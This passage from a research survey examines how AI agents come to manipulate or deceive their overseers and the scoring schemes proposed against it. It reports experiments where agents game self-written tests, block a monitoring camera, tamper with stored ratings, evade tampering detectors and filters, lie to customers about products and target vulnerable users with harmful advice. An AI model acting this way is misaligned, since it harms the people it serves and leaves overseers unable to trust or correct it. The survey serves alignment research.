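But Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the overseer wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Suppose the agent makes an unusual mistake and the overseer objects. Under the default policy, the agent wouldn't have made the mistake, so it would have had no objection to heed.

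The counterfactual standard also doesn't remove her power to stop the plan. The assistant might score the outcome by what an uninfluenced overseer would have thought, but the real overseer still decides whether the plan is finished. If an uninfluenced overseer would have valued the finished plan at 10, slanting still scores 9, compared with 6 for not slanting.

#### Leaving her state of mind out of the calculation

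A path-specific objective goes further, by replacing the overseer's state of mind with a default one wherever it would affect the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* starts by marking parts of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. If Z is the delicate part and ā a default act, the agent scores an act a by

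U( a, Z(ā) )

The rest of the world responds to a, while Z takes the value it would have had after ā.

In the paper's example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate assumes that pushing won't clear the path, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Likewise, an assistant of this kind wouldn't mislead its overseer to protect a plan, but it might take advantage of a misunderstanding that someone else caused.

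The next table applies three ways of scoring to the stopping example, with the plain briefing as the default.

| How the agent scores a briefing | Plan always worth 10: plain, slanted | Plan bad 40% of the time, stops only when bad: plain, slanted |
|---|---|---|
| By what will really happen | 6, **9** | **6**, 3 |
| As if she will have read the plain briefing | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| As if nobody will stop the plan | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |

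If the calculation leaves out her real state of mind, the agent has no reason to slant the briefing, but also no reason to inform her. If the plain briefing took slightly more work to write, the agent would choose the slanted one in every tied case. Where the plan is sometimes bad, she would lose 3 points as a result.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identify the same weakness in causal indifference, an earlier proposal that they treat as a path-specific objective. The agent plans both for being told to stop and for not being told, but ignores its own influence on which happens. It therefore prepares to stop properly, but has no incentive to keep the human well informed.

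*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a related method to make an agent accept changes to its goal. It assumes that the agent can reject an update at no cost, and scores each act as if the agent had done so. It then adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

score = Q(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts the update, and Q(s, a₀) if it rejects it

where Q(s, a₀) is the value, by the original goal, of taking the act in situation s while rejecting the update. An agent that spends effort on heading off updates loses points and gains nothing, so it accepts them. If the assistant treats a stop as an update, this corresponds to the bottom row of the table, with δ added. The assistant no longer gains by talking her out of a stop, but the bonus doesn't reward it for helping her decide well.

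Carey and Everitt suggest making good information a requirement. Their agent maximises its ordinary objective subject to three constraints:

- it shuts down whenever the human tells it to;
- she is vigilant, meaning that she asks it to stop whenever stopping looks better given the information she has and the agent's actual policy;
- shutting it down never leaves her worse off than a neutral level, so it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

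Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting these constraints is beneficial on average. But vigilance allows the overseer to stop the agent more often than necessary, so the agent can still talk her out of needless stops without violating it. If the plan is always worth 10, the slanted briefing satisfies all three constraints and still scores 9. The agent could also manipulate her about other matters. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The constraints are also hard to apply, because vigilance and harm depend on the overseer's true values, and designers who could fully specify those would have much less need for her instructions.

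#### Influence without an incentive

An agent may change its overseer's views even if it gains nothing by doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* therefore requires the delicate part of the world to be stable, so that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to harm it by accident.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific scoring in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' preferences as delicate. It slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But accurate recommendations still changed readers' preferences, and even random ones caused some drift. Similarly, an overseer who reads an assistant's messages every day may come to share its emphasis even if the assistant doesn't slant them.

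Designers also have to predict how the delicate part would have developed under the default. They can't measure this by experiment alone, except for effects within a single step, but they can calculate it in a simulation or estimate it with further assumptions. For a human overseer, they would have to model what she would have believed after a briefing she never read.

### Which version of her does the scoring?

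The remedies above rely on an overseer from an earlier time or from an imagined course of events. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment, which differ mainly in which version of a person scores each step.

| Objective | Who or what sets the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | Rewards changing him so that later scores rise |
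| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Ignores his earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | Can hold him to views he would have outgrown |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as he would have become if the AI had done nothing | Gives up on helping him improve further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, using only policies that leave his development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
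| Myopic reward | The person now, for the present step only | Can still reward influence that works at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Policy-level approval is closest to initial reward, which can lock a person into the views he starts with. In the Bob example, a system scored by initial reward leaves him alone if he starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, it keeps showing them to him, and draws him back in if he recovers. Scoring the system again later may not help, because Bob will still want the same thing. An overseer who fixed her standpoint after a year of slanted briefings could have the same problem.

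A fixed standard can also reward an AI for moving someone away from it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that scores everything by this initial ambition encourages him to become one. He then dislikes the life and rates each step −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. The AI has changed his preferences because the change comes with the life he originally wanted. Natural-shifts reward has the same problem, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

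In Carroll and colleagues' version of initial reward, the reward functions score acts and outcomes but can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another. U₀ in the policy-level formula can, so the overseer can mark down a course of events in which the assistant talks her out of her doubts or holds her to a choice she has come to regret. This protects her only to the extent that she recognises such cases when she judges the policy.

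ParetoUD relies less on any one standpoint. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. From the allowed policies, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Suppose the overseer would score having no assistant at 3, whatever she had read. Before day 1 she gave the slanted policy a 2, so ParetoUD rules it out even if her later self would give it a 9. The plain policy passes if the overseer who has read the slanted briefing would still give it at least 3. Bob's two selves disagree too strongly for this to work. The sceptic objects to every conspiracy theory the system might show him, so the system can only do nothing.

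## Do trained systems behave as these incentives predict?

In small or simulated settings, trained systems mostly behave as these incentives predict. When training adds up rewards over several steps, they learn to make the later rewards easier to earn. When training rewards each act only by that act's own rating, they usually don't do this, though they can still mislead whoever rates the act.

### An agent that writes its own tests

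Farquhar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, a programming task. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote the program. A separate, unchanging copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, less a small penalty for length.

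Trivial tests in step 1 therefore make step 2 easier, much as a slanted briefing makes the overseer easier to please on day 2. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents ten times with each of two methods, using the same ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the program's later reward, whereas MONA optimised only the present rating.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, its only test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned any list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs returned a fixed answer.

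The ordinary agent earned more observed reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on good-quality tests that it hadn't written. Someone who saw only the training scores would have picked the wrong agent. Both agents tried the trick during training, but only the ordinary one learned it, so the incentive probably explains the result better than differences in what they tried.

The experiment is artificial in some ways. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways. The agent also changed a set of tests rather than a person's beliefs. And MONA does not prevent a one-step cheat in which the program recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers.

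### An agent that can block the camera

The same researchers studied longer plans in a simulated 4×4 grid, where an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. The agent can get both in by blocking the camera with one while it pushes the other.

| What the agent does | Observed reward | True reward |
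|---|---|---|
| Pushes in one box while the camera watches | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both | 2 | 0 |

The table leaves out a penalty of 0.01 points per move. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the penalty totals at most half a point, and a farsighted agent always gains by cheating if it can.

The researchers calculated the MONA agent's approval from how well each move served the intended plan. An agent that looked one step ahead didn't cheat, and agents that looked further ahead cheated more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job well. Even with large errors, though, they could find a horizon long enough for good work and too short for cheating, because they knew how many moves the cheat took. Designers of a real system usually wouldn't know this.

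Another test started MONA training from an agent that always cheated. The agent stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as it would have from scratch. This is stronger evidence about incentives than a result where an agent never cheats, because that agent may not have found the cheat.

#### When the overseer is a learned model

The approval in these tests came from someone who effectively knew the right answer. Heath used the same grid to test less ideal sources: exact approval with random noise added, approval with a deliberate error, and approval from a model that had learned to judge. The learned version used two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the cheat. The agent's rating was the difference between the two probabilities.

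| Training | Cheats | Does the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the bottom row comes from Heath's own run. Heath gives no separate figures for the noisy and deliberately wrong versions, but says that strong cheating didn't return under any form of learned approval.

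The 0% in the bottom row is weak evidence of safety. This agent usually failed to get any box into the hole, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Cheating also takes more moves than doing the job properly, so an unskilled agent would probably learn it later. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might have become competent, with or without cheating.

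### Blocks that store the feedback

*REALab* is an older test bed that makes feedback part of a simulated 3D environment. The distance between two blocks encodes each rating, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the rating it receives.

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored rating ever differed from the true rating by more than 10.

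They compared ordinary farsighted agents with myopic agents that learned from approval and with decoupled agents, which carry out one act while the overseer rates another. They built Q-learning and policy-gradient versions of both the myopic and the decoupled agents.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, farsighted | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
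| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental knocks. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more than such accidents would explain. The Q-learning version tampered somewhat more, and more still (19%) without its correction for acts that the agent asks about often.

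Most of the improvement came from switching to myopic approval, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. Much as the theory predicts, the myopic agents tampered when they had an opportunity but didn't go looking for one. They gathered apples until their route took them past a block, then threw it to get a high rating and went back to the apples.

Penalizing detected tampering did not help. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

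Decoupling worked better here than its proof guarantees. The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating equally, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that this isn't true in REALab. But their approval came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, so the overseer was unusually well informed. The overseer was also a fixed program, so an agent that moved the blocks changed the recorded ratings but not how the overseer judged actions.

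### Rating before or after the results

In all these experiments, the agents that did well received approval before anyone saw the results of their actions. But Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that people who rate an AI system before seeing the results can teach it to mislead them.

In one experiment, researchers trained shopping chatbots, using a larger language model to play the customer. The customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the features of the three products available. After they talk, the customer buys one of the products or nothing, and rates the service.

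To measure how well the chatbot really served the customer, the researchers gave each purchase a score:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product lacks the feature;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.67. If none of the three televisions is suitable, she scores 0 with an honest chatbot and −1 with one that makes a sale.

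Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings that customers gave after finding out whether the product had a given feature, which they call hindsight. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked. In the version that used Llama-2-7B, this chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' real score fell to −0.71. Hindsight training gave a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher real score, 0.18.

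The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, using the newer Llama-3-8B. Everyone rated the service before and after learning how the purchase had turned out.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

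People couldn't tell the chatbots apart while talking to them. The difference appeared only later, when customers of the chatbot with immediate ratings found out what they had bought.

This seems to conflict with another result from Farquhar and colleagues. They trained an agent to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from its summaries. Using applicants' nationality raised the final reward, but the designers wanted the agent to ignore it. When approval came from a rater who judged only the summary, the MONA agent ignored nationality. The researchers then based approval on results. A separate, fixed model made the decision from the summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent used nationality again, even though it was still myopic.

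#### How both results can be true

An early rating rewards whatever raises the overseer's expectations, while a late one rewards whatever improves the results she sees. Suppose an assistant can either do an honest job worth 6, or promise a job worth 9 and deliver one worth 4. It may also be able to alter the record so that the poor job looks like a 9.

| | Rated on the promise | Rated on the results she sees |
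|---|---|---|
| Honest promise, job worth 6 | 6 | 6 |
| False promise, job worth 4 | **9** | 4 |
| False promise, job worth 4, altered record | **9** | **9** |

If the overseer waits for the results before rating, the assistant has no reason to lie unless it can alter the record. In that case, it gains by deceiving her no matter when she rates.

Liang and colleagues' chatbots were in a safer position than the agent in the camera world, which could interfere with the device that checked its work. A fixed table listed which televisions had 8K resolution, and nothing the chatbot told the customer could change it. Their method deliberately keeps the conversation out of the simulation that produces the results, so even an inaccurate simulator can't reward the chatbot for distorting the simulation. When they used the small chatbot's underlying model as the simulator, the real score was still 0.12.

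The two experiments also differ in whether a good result meant the agent had done what people wanted. In the television experiment, the result is whether the television has the feature, which is exactly what the customer cares about. In the loan task, the final reward favoured decisions the designers didn't want, so approval based on that reward led the agent to favour them too.

Farquhar and colleagues responded to *RLHS* directly. For future systems that plan better than people do, they consider it safer to rely on the overseer's forecast than to let results affect the rating, and they would deal with flattery by other means. Their argument is strongest when an agent can influence many things that affect the results and nobody can list them all. For a shop that can check its own stock, rating with hindsight is probably better.

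The shopping results suggest a risk for policy-level approval. An overseer who approves a policy from the agent's own description is much like a customer who rates a chatbot before seeing what she bought. If the overseer waited for the real results, she would lose her earlier standpoint, but she could look at simulated results before day 1. This would expose some false promises, as long as the agent doesn't control the simulator.

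### Chatbots that train on their users' feedback

A chatbot that learns from its users' feedback can influence its overseers, because they are the users it talks to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users' approval and disapproval, such as a thumbs up or down, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

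In one task, users asked the chatbot to book a trip. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling. Both responses meet the earlier definition of manipulation.

In another task, closer to the slanted briefing, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic if it applies to every user, but it shows that a system can learn to change users in ways that improve their later ratings.

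Users who asked about politics rated the chatbot higher when it agreed with them, and it learned to agree even with extreme views. This flattery needn't be manipulation in the sense used here, since the chatbot can get approval without changing anyone's opinion.

#### Only some users need to be exploitable

Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did in conversations resembling therapy. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot still learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them to harm themselves, while it treated almost everyone else properly.

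An overseer who checks a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect it, since the chatbot scored about the same on them as before training.

Paid raters may be harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it, though it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant that works for one overseer every day is more like the chatbot, since it has plenty of time to learn her weaknesses.

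#### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and more often steered users away from booking, which the filter had trouble recognising. As with the tampering detector in REALab, training produced behaviour that the check missed.

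#### What the chatbot was trying to do

When Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Its reasoning sometimes included a plan to mislead users for their own benefit, but very rarely included a harmful aim without such a justification.

The chatbot may therefore have learned to rationalise whatever training rewarded, without having approval itself as a goal. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so these texts aren't enough to establish whether the chatbot had that goal.

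### When systems don't follow the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game that didn't turn out as they expected. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to bid more than the other in half of them. Over the whole series, both would have earned more by taking turns to win for a penny. Ordinary training rewarded this, and the agents sometimes tried it and earned more. But they returned to bidding up to their limits, just as myopic agents did. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training several agents at once over long episodes.

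Williams and colleagues found something similar when they trained chatbots to look as many as ten steps ahead. In theory, the longer horizon should have made manipulation more rewarding, but these chatbots behaved about as badly as those that looked one or two steps ahead. The researchers thought unstable training had prevented the chatbots from learning more.

A system can also keep a habit that training no longer rewards. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality instead of penalising them. The agent still didn't mention it, probably because the model had avoided the subject before this training.

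Better training methods would probably make systems behave more as their incentives predict, whether those incentives are safe or unsafe. Good behaviour from a weakly trained system is therefore poor evidence that its incentives are safe.

### How old the models are

Most of the language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Gemma 2 family. Williams and colleagues used Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters to check their main results. The REALab agents date from 2020 and could only move around and collect things. Heath's experiment is from March 2026, but its agent is a small network acting on a grid.

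*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026) uses somewhat newer models. It optimises the written instructions given to Qwen3-30B-A3B, using scores from an AI judge, GPT-5-mini. A behaviour counts as reward hacking if it raises the judge's score while lowering the true score. In one task, part of the true score comes from a judge that sees the solution without the model's comments, which could bias it. The study also checks whether the instructions or the model's reasoning openly state the hack.

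All these models are more than a year old and much weaker than today's best. The o3 checkpoints in the earlier experiment on implanted beliefs were more capable than most of them, but had no way to change their grader. Stronger models would probably be better at finding ways to influence an overseer. They might also understand better what she wants, so they wouldn't necessarily manipulate her more.

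### What a direct test would compare

None of these experiments trains an agent on a single rating that an overseer gives to a whole policy before the agent acts. They test some parts of this setup: short horizons, separating the rated act from the executed one, and the timing of ratings. A direct test would have to vary the overseer's standpoint separately from what she rates, because changing both at once wouldn't show which one mattered.

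The two-day briefing job could serve as the task, provided the researchers know how hard the job is and how good the work is. An AI model could play the overseer. The researchers would save a copy of the model before day 1 and use that copy whenever the judgment is supposed to come from the overseer's earlier standpoint. They would then train assistants in five ways.

| What the overseer rates | When she judges | What the theory predicts |
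|---|---|---|
| Each act, with the ratings added up | As the acts happen | Slanted briefings |
| Each act, with only its own rating counting | Before she reads the briefing | Plain briefings |
| Each act, with the ratings added up | From the saved standpoint | Plain briefings, but perhaps many small omissions |
| The whole policy | From the saved standpoint | Plain briefings if she understands the policy |
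| The whole policy | After day 2 | Slanted briefings |

To test the prediction about omissions, the researchers would need a longer version of the job, such as the ten weekly reports, because a two-day job has too little to leave out.

The overseer would also need a policy she can read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* suggests a practical way to provide one, because written instructions are a kind of policy. The saved overseer could score each set of instructions before the assistant uses it, and training would keep the highest-scoring set. The score must not depend on what happens when the assistant follows the instructions, because the experiment would then test late approval.

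Written instructions don't fully determine what a model does, so the researchers should check whether the overseer can predict what the assistant will do. They should also run the whole-policy test twice, once with the assistant's own description of its policy and once with a neutral description by someone else. If slanted briefings appear only with the assistant's description, the assistant probably misled the earlier overseer. If they appear with both, that overseer may have misjudged an accurate description, or the assistant may not be following its instructions.

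The researchers can't tell from high ratings whether the overseer has been manipulated, so they would need other measurements. They could ask her factual questions about the job before and after the briefing to see whether it made her beliefs more accurate. They could also have her score the same sample of old work both times. If her scores rise while her beliefs become less accurate, the briefing has probably lowered her standards by misleading her.

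The assistants should have equally capable models, the same amount of training and the same total hours of the overseer's attention. The last condition matters because an overseer who studies a whole policy for an hour might spot a slant that she would miss in a minute. To avoid the problem in Heath's experiment, the researchers should compare slanting only among assistants that do the job about equally well. They could also start some assistants off with a habit of slanting, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the cheating agent in the camera world. If an assistant gave up the habit under one kind of approval but kept it under another, that would be good evidence that the kind of approval made the difference.

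Real people would be more convincing overseers than a simulated one, but researchers can't save a copy of a person before day 1. They could instead recruit two groups at random and give both the same introduction to the job. One group would work with the assistant, and the other would judge its policies without interacting with it. The second group's average score would estimate the average score the first group would have given at the start.
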